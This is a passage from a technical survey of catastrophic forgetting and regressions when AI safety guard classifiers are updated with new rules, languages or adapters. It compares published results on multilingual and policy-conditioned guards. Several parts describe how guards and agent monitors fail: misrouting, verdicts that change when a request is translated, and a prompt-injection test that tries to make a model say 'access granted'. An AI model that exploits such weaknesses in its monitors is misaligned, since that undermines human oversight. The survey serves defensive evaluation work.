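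The router's F1 was above 80% on three safety tests, so it still made a substantial number of wrong choices. It also selects only one adapter, even when a response contains several harms. Covering a new type of harm requires retraining the router, which is itself a classifier and can lose its ability to recognize earlier types.

If the router picks the wrong adapter, the system can miss messages that the original guard would catch. Suppose the original guard catches 90% of English self-harm messages and the loan-scam adapter catches 40% of them. If the router sends 2% of these messages to the loan-scam adapter, recall falls only to 89%. But if it misroutes 30% of the messages that mix English with the new language, recall on those falls to 75%. Tests that load the correct adapter by hand won't reveal this problem, so the team has to test the whole system, including on very short messages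 and text in an unusual script.

Even with perfect language detection, the system would send every self-harm message in the new language to an adapter that has learned only loan scams, though the original guard might have caught more of those messages. Choosing by policy is easier when the operator knows the user's country from their account, because the system doesn't have to guess it from the text.

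How adapters are combined also affects performance. *UoB-NLP at SemEval-2025 Task 11* (2025) compares several setups for detecting emotions in text. In Amharic, scores ranged from 0.38 to 0.67, depending on the adapters and the underlying model. A setup with a separate language adapter scored lowest, while setups without adapters scored 0.52 and 0.54.

It is safer to run both the original guard and the adapted version on each message and block the message if either flags it. If the original's threshold is unchanged, this keeps all of its correct detections. However, it roughly doubles the computation and can raise the false alarm rate. If the two versions flag 5% and 4% of harmless messages, together they flag between 5% and 9%, depending on how much their errors overlap. This arrangement also cannot relax a rule. For example, after cannabis is legalized, the original guard would still block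 questions about growing it.

### Comparing the methods

The table compares what each method needs and how well the experiments support its ability to preserve old performance.

| Method | Data | Weights | Added cost | Evidence for retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EWC | New labels, and old examples once | Old guard | Longer training and more memory | Mixed results on other models |
| LR ADJUST | New labels | Old guard | None | Consistent gains on three multilingual tasks |
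| Interpolation | New labels; the experiments also used all the old data | Old and updated guards | Testing several values of α | Fewer negative flips in text classifiers |
| Guard Vector | None | Guard, its base model and a local model with the same architecture | Very little | Better scores in the new language; English and harm categories untested |
| Merging search | A labeled validation set for each policy | Several classifiers with the same architecture | Up to 50 merges and tests per policy | Small gains on the target policy; other policies untested |
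| Separate adapters | New labels for each adapter | Old guard | Some memory and a router | Old answers are exact when the adapter is off; routing errors untested in guards |

Of these methods, only Guard Vector produces a new guard for a team with no labels in the new language, and it requires a suitable local model. A team with a few hundred labels could start with a low learning rate and then try interpolation, since both take little compute and leave the guard's architecture unchanged. Both can also be combined with replay. In the experiments by Winata and colleagues, combining replay with LR ADJUST reduced forgetting more than replay alone on all three tasks, and more than LR ADJUST alone on two of them.

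## Experiments that change the written policy and leave the weights alone

A team can also localize a guard by rewriting its instructions. A policy-conditioned guard takes the rules as input with each message, so the team can change them without changing the weights. This prevents catastrophic forgetting, but the new text can still cause regressions by changing verdicts on messages the edit wasn't meant to affect.

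### Training a guard to follow its rules

The SafeEditBench experiments showed that a guard can ignore the policy in its input. To prevent this, developers train it on data in which the correct answer depends on both the message and the policy.

*SingGuard* creates such data by widening a rule, narrowing it, or adding an exemption, then relabeling an existing example under the edited text. It also varies how the policy looks. Some inputs contain the full taxonomy, some a single rule, and some several rules merged under a new title, so the model can't rely on familiar names or a fixed order.

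*AdaGuard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) trained guards to check an agent's actions against policies of 1 to 100 rules. Some training examples change a rule while the actions stay the same, and others change the actions under a fixed policy. A third group reorders or renumbers the rules, or adds relevant rules that the agent did not break. The verdict should not change in this third group, so these examples teach the guard the stability a team needs when it adds its own rule.

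Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyShiftGuard*, built an image guard and put the comparison between policies into the training loss. For each image, they pair a policy that forbids it with one that allows it:

L_pair = max(0, m − [s_forbid − s_allow])

Here s_forbid and s_allow are the model's scores for "unsafe" under the two policies, and m is the smallest gap that avoids a penalty. If m is 1, scores of 2.0 and 1.6 give a penalty of 0.6, while scores of 2.0 and 0.5 give none. A guard that ignores the policy gives both inputs the same score, so its penalty is always m. Without this term, the average F1 of the 7-billion-parameter model was 59.2 instead of 76.9.

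### Case libraries

A guard can also apply a policy without reading any rules, by comparing each message with past decisions. Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CaseLaw*, built such a system at Xiaohongshu, the Chinese social network also known as RedNote. It works in four steps:

1. A fixed model summarizes a post in a standard format, which includes its main claim, its topic and the most suspicious phrases word for word.
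2. A second fixed model turns the summary into an embedding, and the system retrieves the 16 most similar cases from a library of 40,000.
3. Each retrieved case has its own similarity threshold. If the post is similar enough, the case casts one vote for its label.
4. The label with the most votes wins. If no case is similar enough, a person reviews the post.

Moderators change the policy by relabeling the affected cases. A relabeled case can only affect posts for which the classifier retrieves it, so a team can list in advance which items in its retention set might be classified differently.

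Such side effects can still be harmful. Suppose the classifier retrieves nine unsafe cases and seven safe ones for a question about making methamphetamine, and each counts as one vote. If four of the unsafe cases are questions about growing cannabis that the team has just relabeled as safe, the vote becomes five unsafe to eleven safe, and the classifier lets the question through.

### The case for frozen weights

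The strongest argument for changing only the written policy is that a team can undo the change. If an edit causes problems, the team can restore the old text or case labels, and the classifier will behave as it did before. The team can also withdraw one edit and keep the rest, whereas returning to the old weights after fine-tuning discards everything the classifier learned in the update.

Conflicting rules can also coexist. An operator can keep one guard in memory and supply the cannabis rule that applies in each user's country.

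Editing a written policy is also fast. OpenAI trained an internal guard, Safety Reasoner, by rewarding consistent judgments on policy-labeling tasks. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI*, this guard lets the company update a policy in production faster than it could retrain a classifier. OpenAI released related open-weight models, called gpt-oss-safeguard, in October 2025, and built on them in March 2026 by publishing ready-made rules for protecting teenagers (OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026)).

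Restoring the old verdicts exactly requires the same software and settings as well as the old policy text, and the guard must not choose its words at random. In *Safety Through Reasoning*, Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025) let their guards sample their answers, and one guard's F1 on a custom-policy test had a standard deviation of 0.022 across four runs. Case libraries can also vary between runs. When Lu and colleagues used general language models to write the summaries, the five most similar cases changed between runs for 8% to 23% of posts, but they never changed with the team's own trained summarizer.

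### Interference between rules

When a guard reads all its rules at once, adding one can change its verdicts under the others. For example, an exemption for cannabis might make the guard flag fewer messages about other drugs, or a long new section on loan scams might make it miss violations of a short rule on self-harm.

None of the experiments on policy-conditioned guards adds a rule and then repeats the old test on the same messages, so the available results give only indirect evidence about interference.

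#### Several policies at once

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) includes a test with several policies in one input. An answer counted as correct only if the model gave the right label under every policy. gpt-oss-safeguard-120b was correct on 46.3% of the texts, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b on 43.6%, Safety Reasoner on 52.2%, and GPT-5 in its reasoning mode on 43.2%.

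These scores are less alarming than they look, because one wrong label makes the whole answer count as wrong. The report does not give the number of policies, but if there were ten and the errors were independent, a guard that was 93% accurate on each would get every label right for only about 48% of the texts. OpenAI did not compare these results with results for the same texts under one policy at a time, which would have shown whether the policies interfere with each other.

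#### Policies of up to 100 rules

AdaGuard's results suggest that a guard trained on long policies can apply them accurately. The 8-billion-parameter version judged 89.5% of all test cases correctly, and 88.4% of those with 51 to 100 rules. But each range of policy lengths has its own test cases, so the comparison doesn't show whether lengthening a policy changes the verdict on a given case. Feng and colleagues trained the guard to ignore irrelevant additions to the policy but didn't test that ability separately.

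The guard caught 82% of the cases with a violation but identified only 66% of the individual rules that the agents had broken. The missed rules matter if different violations lead to different responses, such as blocking a payment or alerting a crisis team.

Ordinary guards do much worse at this task. Qwen3Guard, the model AdaGuard was trained from, caught 26% of the violations when given the same policies, because it kept applying its own taxonomy. A guard that handles one kind of policy well can also do worse on another. DynaGuard, an earlier policy-conditioned guard, scored 80.1% on DynaBench, the test published with DynaGuard, compared with AdaGuard's 76.8%, but it scored only 64.1% on AdaGuard's test.

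Training a guard to follow a written policy is itself an update that could cause forgetting. Feng and colleagues did not retest AdaGuard on the general safety tests that Qwen3Guard was built for.

#### Added and removed rules in SingGuard

*SingGuard* tests something closer to a policy update. Its test has 2,000 examples, split equally among four situations, and each policy has two to five rules. The table gives accuracy for Qwen3-VL-8B, a general model, and for SingGuard when it reasons through the rules before answering.

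| Default label of the content | Rules in the test | Correct answer | Qwen3-VL-8B | SingGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | Old rule removed, new rule forbids it | Unsafe | 52.4% | 75.8% |
| Safe | New rule forbids it | Unsafe | 38.0% | 57.0% |
| Unsafe | Old rule removed, nothing forbids it | Safe | 73.8% | 72.2% |
| Safe | Nothing forbids it | Safe | 94.4% | 91.6% |

SingGuard enforces new rules much better than the general model, with only slightly more false alarms. But the default label still influences its verdicts. In the last two rows, no rule forbids the content, yet SingGuard flags 27.8% of what the default taxonomy labels unsafe and 8.4% of the rest. When a new rule forbids content, SingGuard catches 76% of what was already unsafe by default but only 57% of what was safe. The general model shows similar gaps, so SingGuard's training is not the only cause, and some of the content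 may be harder to judge.

If a team deletes its cannabis rule, the guard may therefore keep flagging many of the questions the rule covered. Stating in the policy that adults may grow cannabis might work better than just deleting the rule, but the experiment did not compare the two.

For retention, the most important situation to test is one where an old rule still forbids the content while the rest of the policy changes. None of the test's four situations covers this, so the scores can't show whether a guard still catches self-harm after someone adds a rule on loan scams.

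#### Verdicts that should change and verdicts that should not

Song and colleagues test whether a guard changes its verdict when a different policy changes the correct answer. Their benchmark uses 265 images under varying policies, and each policy contains one rule from each of seven categories. Their Policy Shift Score uses pairs of inputs with the same image but opposite correct answers. A guard gets credit only if it judges both inputs correctly, so one that flags everything scores zero.

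Many guards that looked adequate by F1 failed this test. GuardReasoner-VL-3B, a guard that reasons before it answers, had an average F1 of 59.2 and a Policy Shift Score of 3.2. The larger PolicyShiftGuard scored 76.9 and 72.1 on the same two measures.

The second stage of PolicyShiftGuard's training, which introduced the paired policies, raised the larger model's Policy Shift Score on unfamiliar policies from 57.5 to 70.4 but lowered it on familiar ones from 83.1 to 73.8. F1 on the familiar policies fell only from 87.8 to 86.8, so anyone looking at F1 alone would have missed most of the loss. The smaller model's score rose slightly on familiar policies and fell slightly on unfamiliar ones.

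The Policy Shift Score excludes pairs whose correct answer stays the same. For example, a guard that correctly blocks a violent image under one policy should still block it after a change to the rule on alcohol. The study does not report how often verdicts flip on such pairs, though one could calculate this from the benchmark because each image appears under seven or eight policies on average.

#### Checking each rule separately

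A team can avoid interference between rules by having the guard check a message against one rule at a time and blocking the message if it violates any of them. The result for self-harm then cannot depend on the text of the fraud rule. SingGuard's fast mode supports this by processing the message once and checking the rules in parallel.

However, false alarms accumulate across rules. If each of 20 rules wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless messages and the errors are independent, the guard flags 9.5% of harmless messages. Exceptions also have to appear in every rule they affect, since the guard no longer receives the rest of the policy.

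If the rules stay together, a team can measure interference without training. It runs the retention set through the same guard with the old and new policy texts and counts the negative flips. Some flips will come from the wording alone, so the team should also test the old policy with its rules reordered or rephrased but unchanged in meaning. Suppose rephrasing flips 10 of 1,000 verdicts from right to wrong, while adding the loan-scam rule flips 40, of which 25 concern self-harm. The new rule has then probably weakened the self-harm rule, and the team can reword the new rule and repeat the test the same day.

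The message itself can also interfere if it contains text that imitates a rule. In one of OpenAI's tests, a user tried to make the model say "access granted" against its instructions. The smaller gpt-oss-safeguard resisted 51% of the time, compared with 64% for the general model it came from. OpenAI ran this test in a chat setting, so the rates may differ when the model works as a classifier.

### A policy change in CaseLaw

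Lu and colleagues tested their case library before and after a real label change. Their data set contains 50,000 posts about conflict between men and women, which expert moderators sorted into four risk levels. New exemptions then changed the labels of 10,000 posts. The table gives precision and recall, averaged over the four levels.

| System | Original policy | Revised policy |
|---|---|---|
| CaseLaw | 84.6%, 83.9% | 82.9%, 82.8% |
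| Fine-tuned 35-billion-parameter model | 77.2%, 76.6% | 65.1%, 65.6% |

CaseLaw lost less than two points, while the fine-tuned model lost 11 to 12. The comparison is probably unfair to fine-tuning, because the paper's description of the baselines does not mention retraining after the change. A classifier that kept its old answers would do about as badly. Suppose it was right on 76.6% of the posts before the change, and was equally accurate on the posts whose labels changed and those whose labels stayed the same. It would still be right on 76.6% of the four fifths whose labels stayed the same, which is about 61% of all posts. The new labels could make its old answers right on at most another 5% of all posts, so its accuracy would fall to between 61% and 66%.

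If the relabeled posts are spread evenly, about 8,000 of them are in the library. Moderators had to supply those new labels, and a team could use the same labels to retrain a classifier. The experiment doesn't show which system does better with the same labels, which would be the fair comparison.

The revised test includes the posts whose labels stayed the same, so it re-tests old cases, but Lu and colleagues score them together with the relabeled posts. Recall for the highest risk level fell from 90.1% to 83.8%, which could mean that CaseLaw now misses some posts it used to catch or that the posts remaining at that level are harder to classify. Separate scores for the two groups would show which explanation is right.

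The library also takes a lot of annotation to start. Besides the 40,000 labeled cases, the developers annotated 100,000 posts to train the summarizer. A team with 500 loan messages could use an existing summarizer to build a small library, but many posts might then have no similar case in it and go to a human reviewer.

### Rules and messages in African languages

A written rule is of little use if the guard misunderstands it or the message. *UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) tested this in ten African languages, including Swahili, Yoruba and Zulu. The researchers started with sensitive questions that 155 local experts had written for an earlier project. For each question, GPT-5 wrote a policy of five to eight rules, and other models wrote one conversation that followed the rules and one that broke them. The researchers then machine-translated the policies and conversations.

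The table gives F1 for three policy-conditioned guards and a much larger general model.

| Model | Everything in English | English policy, African-language conversation | Both in an African language |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 97.3 | 84.9 | 78.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 95.1 | 81.5 | 52.0 |
| DynaGuard, 8B | 82.1 | 67.8 | 75.4 |
| DeepSeek 3.1, 671B | 98.4 | 83.1 | 80.6 |

Every model did worse outside English. About half of the conversations break the rules, so a guard that flagged everything would score about 67. DynaGuard barely beat that with English policies. Error rates also varied by language, at 19% for Swahili and 41% for Ewe with English policies.

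Translating the policy worsened the performance of both OpenAI guards but improved DynaGuard's, so a team should test its policy in both languages. The 120-billion-parameter guard dropped by 30 points with the translated policy. Abdullahi and colleagues suggest that its safety training fitted English patterns too closely, but they did not test this.

Poor translation may account for some of the losses. An automatic quality check gave the translated policies lower scores than the translated conversations in all ten languages, and the average Igbo policy scored 43%. The researchers discarded pairs that scored below a cutoff, which left 98 of the 388 Igbo test items. They set the cutoff with the help of one native speaker in each of four languages and applied it to the other languages. A team that translates its policy should have a native speaker check every rule, since one mistranslated exception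 can affect every message it covers.

The experiment changes the language of the rules but adds no new rule, so it doesn't re-test existing ones. OpenAI's multilingual results don't test this either, because they come from general-knowledge questions in a chat setting, but they hint at which languages the guard may handle poorly. With the most reasoning, the larger model answered 85% correctly in Spanish, 73% in Swahili and 60% in Yoruba.

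A policy can also include a glossary of local slurs and euphemisms, which would take far less work than collecting training examples. But the classifier still has to use the rest of the sentence to tell an insult from a complaint about being insulted.

### Reasoning, accuracy and cost

Many policy-conditioned guards write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. Sreedhar and colleagues tested whether this helps with new policies by training the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model with and without explanations from a larger model. One test includes bans on financial and tax advice, and another has policies that contradict the usual safety rules, such as one that permits slurs in a game.

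Reasoning raised average F1 on these custom policies from 0.845 to 0.878, with nearly all of the gain on the contradictory ones. On ordinary safety tests, it raised F1 by only 0.009. A reasoning guard trained on 500 examples scored 0.864 on the custom policies, higher than the version without reasoning trained on the full data set. The researchers tested each policy on its own and did not re-test old rules after adding new ones. All their data were in English.

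In PolicyShiftGuard, by contrast, reasoning lowered average F1 from 76.9 to 64.6. That study used images and trained the two versions differently in the second stage, but the version with reasoning also scored lower after the first stage. A team can't assume that reasoning will make a guard follow its rules better.

The table gives the time per item and the score on new or changing policies. The hardware and tests differ between systems, so the times are comparable only within each system.

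| System | Mode | Time per item | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama guard (Sreedhar and colleagues) | No reasoning | 0.019 s | F1 0.845 |
| | One sentence | 0.026 s | F1 0.854 |
| | Full reasoning | 0.051 s | F1 0.878 |
| SingGuard | Fast | 0.43 s | 72.0% accuracy |
| | Hybrid | 0.67 s | 73.8% accuracy |
| | Slow | 7.28 s | 74.2% accuracy |

SingGuard's hybrid mode stops after the first word if the model is confident and reasons only when it isn't. It keeps most of the slow mode's gain in less than a tenth of the time.

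A small fine-tuned classifier needs even less computation. The smaller gpt-oss-safeguard has 21 billion parameters and uses 3.6 billion of them for each token, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*. AdaptiveGuard, the classifier that researchers updated with new attacks, has 137 million in total, so it needs roughly one twenty-sixth of the computation per token. It also processes fewer tokens because it reads no policy and writes no explanation. With gpt-oss-safeguard, an operator can process the policy once and reuse the result if the policy comes first in the input and stays the same, but the model must generate new reasoning for every message.

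The extra computation does not guarantee better results on a stable policy. OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labels can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and suggests training one for complex risks where accuracy matters most. A written policy therefore best suits a team that has few labels or expects its rules to change often.

OpenAI combines the two approaches. In areas such as biology and self-harm, small, high-recall classifiers select the relevant content, and Safety Reasoner then checks it against the detailed policy. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* reports that safety reasoning still took up to 16% of all computation in some launches.

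This arrangement limits what a new rule can do. If the first classifier doesn't recognize loan scams in the new language, those messages never reach the guard that reads the rule. The team then has to retrain the classifier, which again risks making it forget what it already catches.

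## What released guard models score outside their home language or policy

Comparisons of released guards show where users have less protection. For example, a guard might catch 59% of unsafe prompts in English but 50% of the same prompts in other languages. The comparisons rarely show why, because the guards usually differ in base model, training data, taxonomy and threshold. A guard that scores low in Thai may have become worse at Thai in an update, or it may never have handled Thai well. Telling which happened requires scores for an earlier version of the same guard on the same items, which few published comparisons include.

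### From Llama Guard 3 to Llama Guard 4

Llama Guard 4 is a drop-in replacement for Llama Guard 3, so many operators may switch without retraining anything. In *LIONGUARD 2*, Tan, Chua and colleagues (2025) tested both releases as baselines for a classifier they built for GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency. The table gives F1 on safe/unsafe decisions for some of their tests.

| Test | Llama Guard 3 (8B) | Llama Guard 4 (12B) |
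|---|---|---|
| RabakBench, Singlish | 55.2 | 60.6 |
| RabakBench, Tamil | 47.3 | 73.0 |
| SGHateCheck, Singlish | 85.9 | 68.8 |
| SGHateCheck, Tamil | 72.1 | 58.8 |
| SGToxicGuard, Singlish | 94.7 | 78.6 |
| SGToxicGuard, Tamil | 87.6 | 77.9 |
| OpenAI moderation, English | 82.2 | 77.5 |
| BeaverTails, English | 68.2 | 67.0 |
| SimpleSafetyTests, English | 87.6 | 98.0 |

RabakBench covers several kinds of harm in Singaporean speech, while SGHateCheck covers only hate speech. After the upgrade, average F1 over Singlish, Malay, Chinese and Tamil rose by 11 points on RabakBench and fell by 17 on SGHateCheck. RabakBench scores improved in all four languages, so a Singaporean team that tested the upgrade only on that benchmark would have missed the decline on hate speech.

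Llama Guard 4 may catch less hate speech and more of the other harms, but Tan and colleagues report scores by category only for the newer release, so this explanation is untested. They also report F1 without separate precision and recall, which understates some of the changes. SimpleSafetyTests contains only unsafe prompts, so recall can be calculated from F1, and it rose from 78% to 96%. SGToxicGuard probably also lacks harmless items, because the researchers map all three of its tasks to hate. If so, recall in Singlish fell from 90% to 65%, and the share of missed messages more than tripled.

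Some of the F1 changes could come from the threshold, which the researchers set at 0.5 for every guard. But *SEA-Guard* also compares the two releases using AUPRC, which doesn't depend on a threshold and so can't be improved by choosing a new one. On its tests of Southeast Asian cultural topics, Llama Guard 4 scored lower in every column. For prompts that people in the region might really write, AUPRC fell from 97.4 to 94.6 in English and from 95.6 to 84.7 in Southeast Asian languages. For responses, it fell from 68.0 to 60.9 in English and from 65.2 to 53.6 in the regional languages.

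The declines are regressions for an operator who replaces Llama Guard 3 with Llama Guard 4. But they are weak evidence of catastrophic forgetting, because Llama Guard 4 has a different base model and was not trained from Llama Guard 3's weights.

### Southeast Asian guards on general tests

SEA-Guard's training data consist entirely of synthetic examples about Southeast Asian culture, about 870,000 per language. Even without general safety data, it does about as well on ordinary harms as guards trained on them. The table gives AUPRC on the general part of the SEA-SafeguardBench test.

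| Task | Llama Guard 3, 8B | Qwen3Guard, 8B | SEA-Guard, 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts, English | 93.9 | 94.8 | 95.9 |
| Prompts, Southeast Asian languages | 90.4 | 91.0 | 93.6 |
| Responses, English | 92.1 | 92.0 | 90.8 |
| Responses, Southeast Asian languages | 86.9 | 89.7 | 89.4 |

SEA-Guard is clearly worse only on English responses, where it scores about a point below the other two. Repeating its training changed the results by less than 0.2 points, so the random seed probably does not explain the difference.

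SEA-Guard was trained from general models, so these scores don't show that local training preserved what an existing guard already caught. Its developers avoided existing guards because they considered those guards' safety policies opaque. They compare SEA-Guard with its base models only on English tests that combine images and text. On these tests, the 12-billion-parameter version beat its base model, Gemma 3, on all seven measures, by 1.4 to 8.4 points. Training on regional text therefore seems to have improved the model's ability to recognize harm more generally.

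In preliminary experiments, adding general data improved scores on general tests but lowered them on cultural content. The developers left the general data out because local harms were their priority. A team that replays a large English data set to protect old categories risks the same drop on cultural content.

*SEALGuard* (Shan, Fu and colleagues, 2025) also started from a general model, SeaLLM, and trained it with LoRA on 14,800 examples in English and nine other languages. Recall rose from 15.1% to 97.2%, and F1 from 25.8 to 98.1. These scores probably overstate what the guard can do. All the harmless test prompts came from Alpaca, the set of everyday instructions, while most of the unsafe ones came from BeaverTails. The training examples had the same sources, so the guard could have learned to recognize each data set's style.

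The study is more informative about Llama Guard 3, which the researchers did not train on these data. They machine-translated each English prompt into all the other languages, so the content stayed the same apart from translation errors. Llama Guard 3 caught 58.8% of the ordinary unsafe prompts in English and 49.6% in the other languages. OpenAI's moderation service caught 59.7% and 29.4%. The smallest Llama Guard 3, with one billion parameters, caught about 45% both in English and in the other languages, but it caught less than the larger version in every language.

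### Llama Guard 3 after training on Polish

The Polish study, *PL-Guard*, comes close to testing forgetting directly. Krasnodębska and colleagues fine-tuned Llama Guard 3 on Polish data, then tested both the original and the fine-tuned model in English and Polish. The table gives macro F1 on the WildGuard test, a set of prompts and responses that they also machine-translated into Polish.

| Version of Llama Guard 3 | English | Polish |
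|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.789 | 0.784 |
| Trained on 6,487 hand-checked Polish texts | 0.796 | 0.794 |
| The same, plus 8,029 translated WildGuard examples | 0.803 | 0.793 |
| The same, plus 135,497 Polish PolyGuard examples | 0.836 | 0.836 |

The English score did not fall after training on Polish alone. The 0.7-point increase in the second row is too small to distinguish from chance. The larger gains in the last row come partly from training on data similar to the test data, because most of PolyGuard's data come from WildGuard's training set. The paper's text describes the original model as better in English, but in its tables the fine-tuned versions score higher on the safe/unsafe decision.

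The model may have kept its English performance because of how the researchers built the Polish data. They had the original Llama Guard label the texts, then corrected its labels by hand. The data therefore kept the old policy, covered all 14 of its harm categories and contained few labels that contradicted the model's confident predictions, the kind of conflict that causes the most forgetting. The 500 loan messages in the running example have none of these advantages.

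This is encouraging evidence for a team that can collect similar data, but it comes from average scores. The English results on WildGuard do not separate the harm categories, so better detection of hate speech could hide worse detection of self-harm. On an English translation of the Polish test, F1 averaged over the categories rose from 0.561 to 0.576. That result is harder to interpret because the table labels the training data for this comparison as English.

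The study also shows that a change of test set can easily be mistaken for a language gap. HerBERT, a small Polish classifier trained on the same 6,487 texts, scored 0.927 on the researchers' own Polish test. On the WildGuard test, it scored 0.678 in Polish and 0.639 in English. The score fell 25 points between the two Polish tests and only another four when the language changed to English.

### English-trained guards in Japanese

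In *WildGuardTestJP*, Kavumba, Bertolissi and colleagues translated the WildGuard test into Japanese and ran released guards on it. They chose a translation model that did not refuse to translate harmful text, had another model grade the translations, and replaced most of those graded as bad. The table gives F1 for three tasks, the third of which is recognizing whether the AI system refused the request.

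| Guard | Harmful prompts | Harmful responses | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma, 9B | 46.2 | 42.4 | Not tested |
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 67.1 | 64.3 | Not tested |
| WildGuard | 77.3 | 67.1 | 89.7 |
| PolyGuard (Qwen version) | 88.5 | 75.0 | 85.5 |
| Qwen3Guard, 8B, strict mode | 87.9 | 77.1 | 89.2 |
| Llama 3 trained on Japanese WildGuard data | 88.5 | 77.0 | 87.7 |

The most useful comparison is between WildGuard and the last model, which was trained on the same content in Japanese. The Japanese model scored 11 points higher on prompts and 10 points higher on responses. But WildGuard was slightly better at detecting refusals, so it can evidently process a good deal of Japanese. Its weakness seems to be classifying harm in Japanese, though the two guards also have different base models.

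Kavumba and colleagues attribute the low scores of Llama Guard and WildGuard to poor transfer of safety knowledge from English. Llama Guard 3's low scores may also be partly due to differences between its policy and the test's, which would lower its score in any language. In the Polish study, it scored almost the same on the English and Polish versions of the WildGuard test (0.789 and 0.784), so most of its disagreement with that test's labels was not due to language. The Japanese study has no English scores to compare with the Japanese ones, so it can't separate the two explanations.

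Human raters checked 200 translated samples, and their labels matched the original English labels for 79.5% of prompts and 87.5% of responses. Differences of a point or two between the best guards therefore mean little, but an 11-point gap is more likely to reflect a real difference.

### Translating only the user's request

*Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (October 2026) isolates the effect of language better than any of these comparisons. Demirkiran and Ernstberger took 1,220 labeled steps from records of AI agents at work and translated only the user's request into German, French, Turkish, Swahili and Amharic. The agent's earlier actions, the tool call under review and the correct label stayed the same. The guard judges the same action in every language, so its verdict should not change.

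Guards sometimes change their verdicts for reasons unrelated to language, so the researchers also ran a placebo test that altered only the spaces in the English request. The general model gpt-oss-120b, used as a guard, changed 12.7% of its verdicts under the placebo. Subtracting each guard's placebo rate from its rate in another language estimates the effect of language. ShieldAgent, a guard built for agents, changed 12.1% of its verdicts in Swahili and 1.6% under the placebo, a difference of 10.5 percentage points.

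Among nine guards with fewer than 13 billion parameters, the average difference was 1.5 points in French, 2.1 in German, 3.1 in Turkish, 4.2 in Swahili and 4.4 in Amharic. Rewording the request in English had less effect. Compared with the placebo, the four guards built specifically for agents changed their verdicts 1.3 to 3.5 points more often when the request was reworded and 2.9 to 7.7 points more often when it was translated.

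A changed verdict can be an improvement, so the study also reports false-positive rates and recall. The table shows several guards on Amharic requests.

| Guard | Verdicts changed by placebo | Verdicts changed by Amharic | Change in false-positive rate | Change in recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldAgent, 7B | 1.6% | 11.9% | −3.8 points | +1.7 points |
| TS-Guard, 7.6B | 4.5% | 8.6% | +1.8 | +0.3 |
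| Nemotron 3.5, 30B | 4.2% | 8.3% | +5.0 | +1.7 |
| Nemotron Nano, 9B | 1.2% | 3.9% | −1.4 | −7.4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0 | 0.0 |

ShieldAgent changed the most verdicts and became slightly more accurate. Nemotron Nano, which had caught only 54% of the attacks in English, changed far fewer verdicts, but most of its changes were newly missed attacks. Counting only changed verdicts would therefore rank these two guards in the wrong order. Across the study, every significant loss of recall occurred in a guard with fewer than 10 billion parameters, while guards with 12 to 30 billion tended to block more harmless steps.

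Gemini 3.8 Flash was perfectly stable, but it also gave the same verdicts when the researchers removed the request. On this test, a strong guard can reach its verdict from the rest of the record. The model's stability here is therefore weak evidence of how it would handle cases where whether an action is acceptable depends on the request.

The damage was concentrated in a few of the 58 requests. When the researchers translated a request for a Paris hotel into Turkish, TS-Guard went from blocking 12% of the request's 26 steps to blocking 92%. The researchers acknowledge that their confidence intervals are probably too narrow, because the steps within a request are far from independent. No one on the team could read Swahili or Amharic, so they used two language models and back-translation to check those requests.

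The agents' reasoning stayed in English. In about 60% of the steps, the record restates the request in English, and several guards changed more verdicts on those steps, perhaps because the request and its restatement were no longer in the same language. An agent that reasons in the user's language would not create this mismatch, so the effect could differ in practice.

The study's design could be used to test an update, though the study itself doesn't involve one. A team could translate the requests in its retention set, leave the rest of each case unchanged, and run the old and new guards on both versions. If translation changes more verdicts beyond the placebo rate with the new guard than with the old one, the update has made the guard more dependent on language.

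### False alarms and missed hate in eleven languages

Sabadin and colleagues tested guards on two kinds of case from the HateCheck suites: harmless statements that resemble hate speech, and statements that express hate without slurs, profanity or explicit insults. The table shows the share of harmless cases that three guards flagged, followed by the share of hateful cases they missed.

| Language | Qwen3Guard, 0.6B | Qwen3Guard, 8B | PolyGuard |
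|---|---|---|---|
| English | 41.3%, 15.0% | 26.2%, 8.6% | 60.7%, 0.7% |
| Arabic | 43.4%, 49.7% | 28.7%, 63.4% | 69.0%, 15.9% |
| Hindi in Latin script | 22.7%, 72.1% | 19.9%, 77.1% | 56.7%, 40.0% |

All three guards flag harmless messages least often in Hindi because they flag few Hindi messages of any kind. They also miss more hate in Hindi than in any other language tested. A team that localizes a guard in response to complaints about false alarms could make the mistake of judging it by false alarms alone.

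Replacing the small Qwen3Guard with the larger one reduced false alarms in all three languages. It also reduced missed hate in English, but in Arabic the share of missed hate rose from 49.7% to 63.4%. The larger model was only slightly better at ranking hateful Arabic messages above harmless ones, which means much of the change came from flagging fewer messages. An operator who upgraded based on the English results would have left Arabic speakers with less protection from this kind of hate.

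PolyGuard's miss rate for hate differed by 39 points between its best and worst languages, whereas chance alone would produce a gap of 13. Its false-alarm rate differed by 12 points, which is no more than expected by chance.

These figures overstate the problem for some uses, because the guards were built to judge requests to an AI system and the researchers tested them on bare hateful statements. All three researchers are affiliated with Tuteliq, which sells systems for detecting harmful behavior, but they tested no commercial product and released their code and results.

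### Categories that disappear in the mapping

Guard models and test sets use different taxonomies, so most comparisons map both to a common list of categories. A category with no match is left out, so the comparison can't show any loss in that category.

Tan and colleagues map every guard to six harms: hate, insults, sexual content, violence, self-harm and other misconduct. Four of Llama Guard 3's categories have no counterpart: specialized advice (such as unqualified medical advice), privacy, intellectual property and elections. The researchers do not count a guard's flags in unmatched categories, so if Llama Guard 4 had stopped catching requests for people's private addresses, none of its scores would have reflected the change. The mapping also drops categories from test sets. In SORRY-Bench, an English test of unsafe requests, 16 of the 45 classes have no match, including personal information,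 fake news and medical advice.

Suppose a guard catches 90% of the harmful messages in each of ten equally large categories, and an update then makes it miss every privacy violation. True recall falls from 90% to 81%, but measured recall stays at 90% if the mapping omits privacy.

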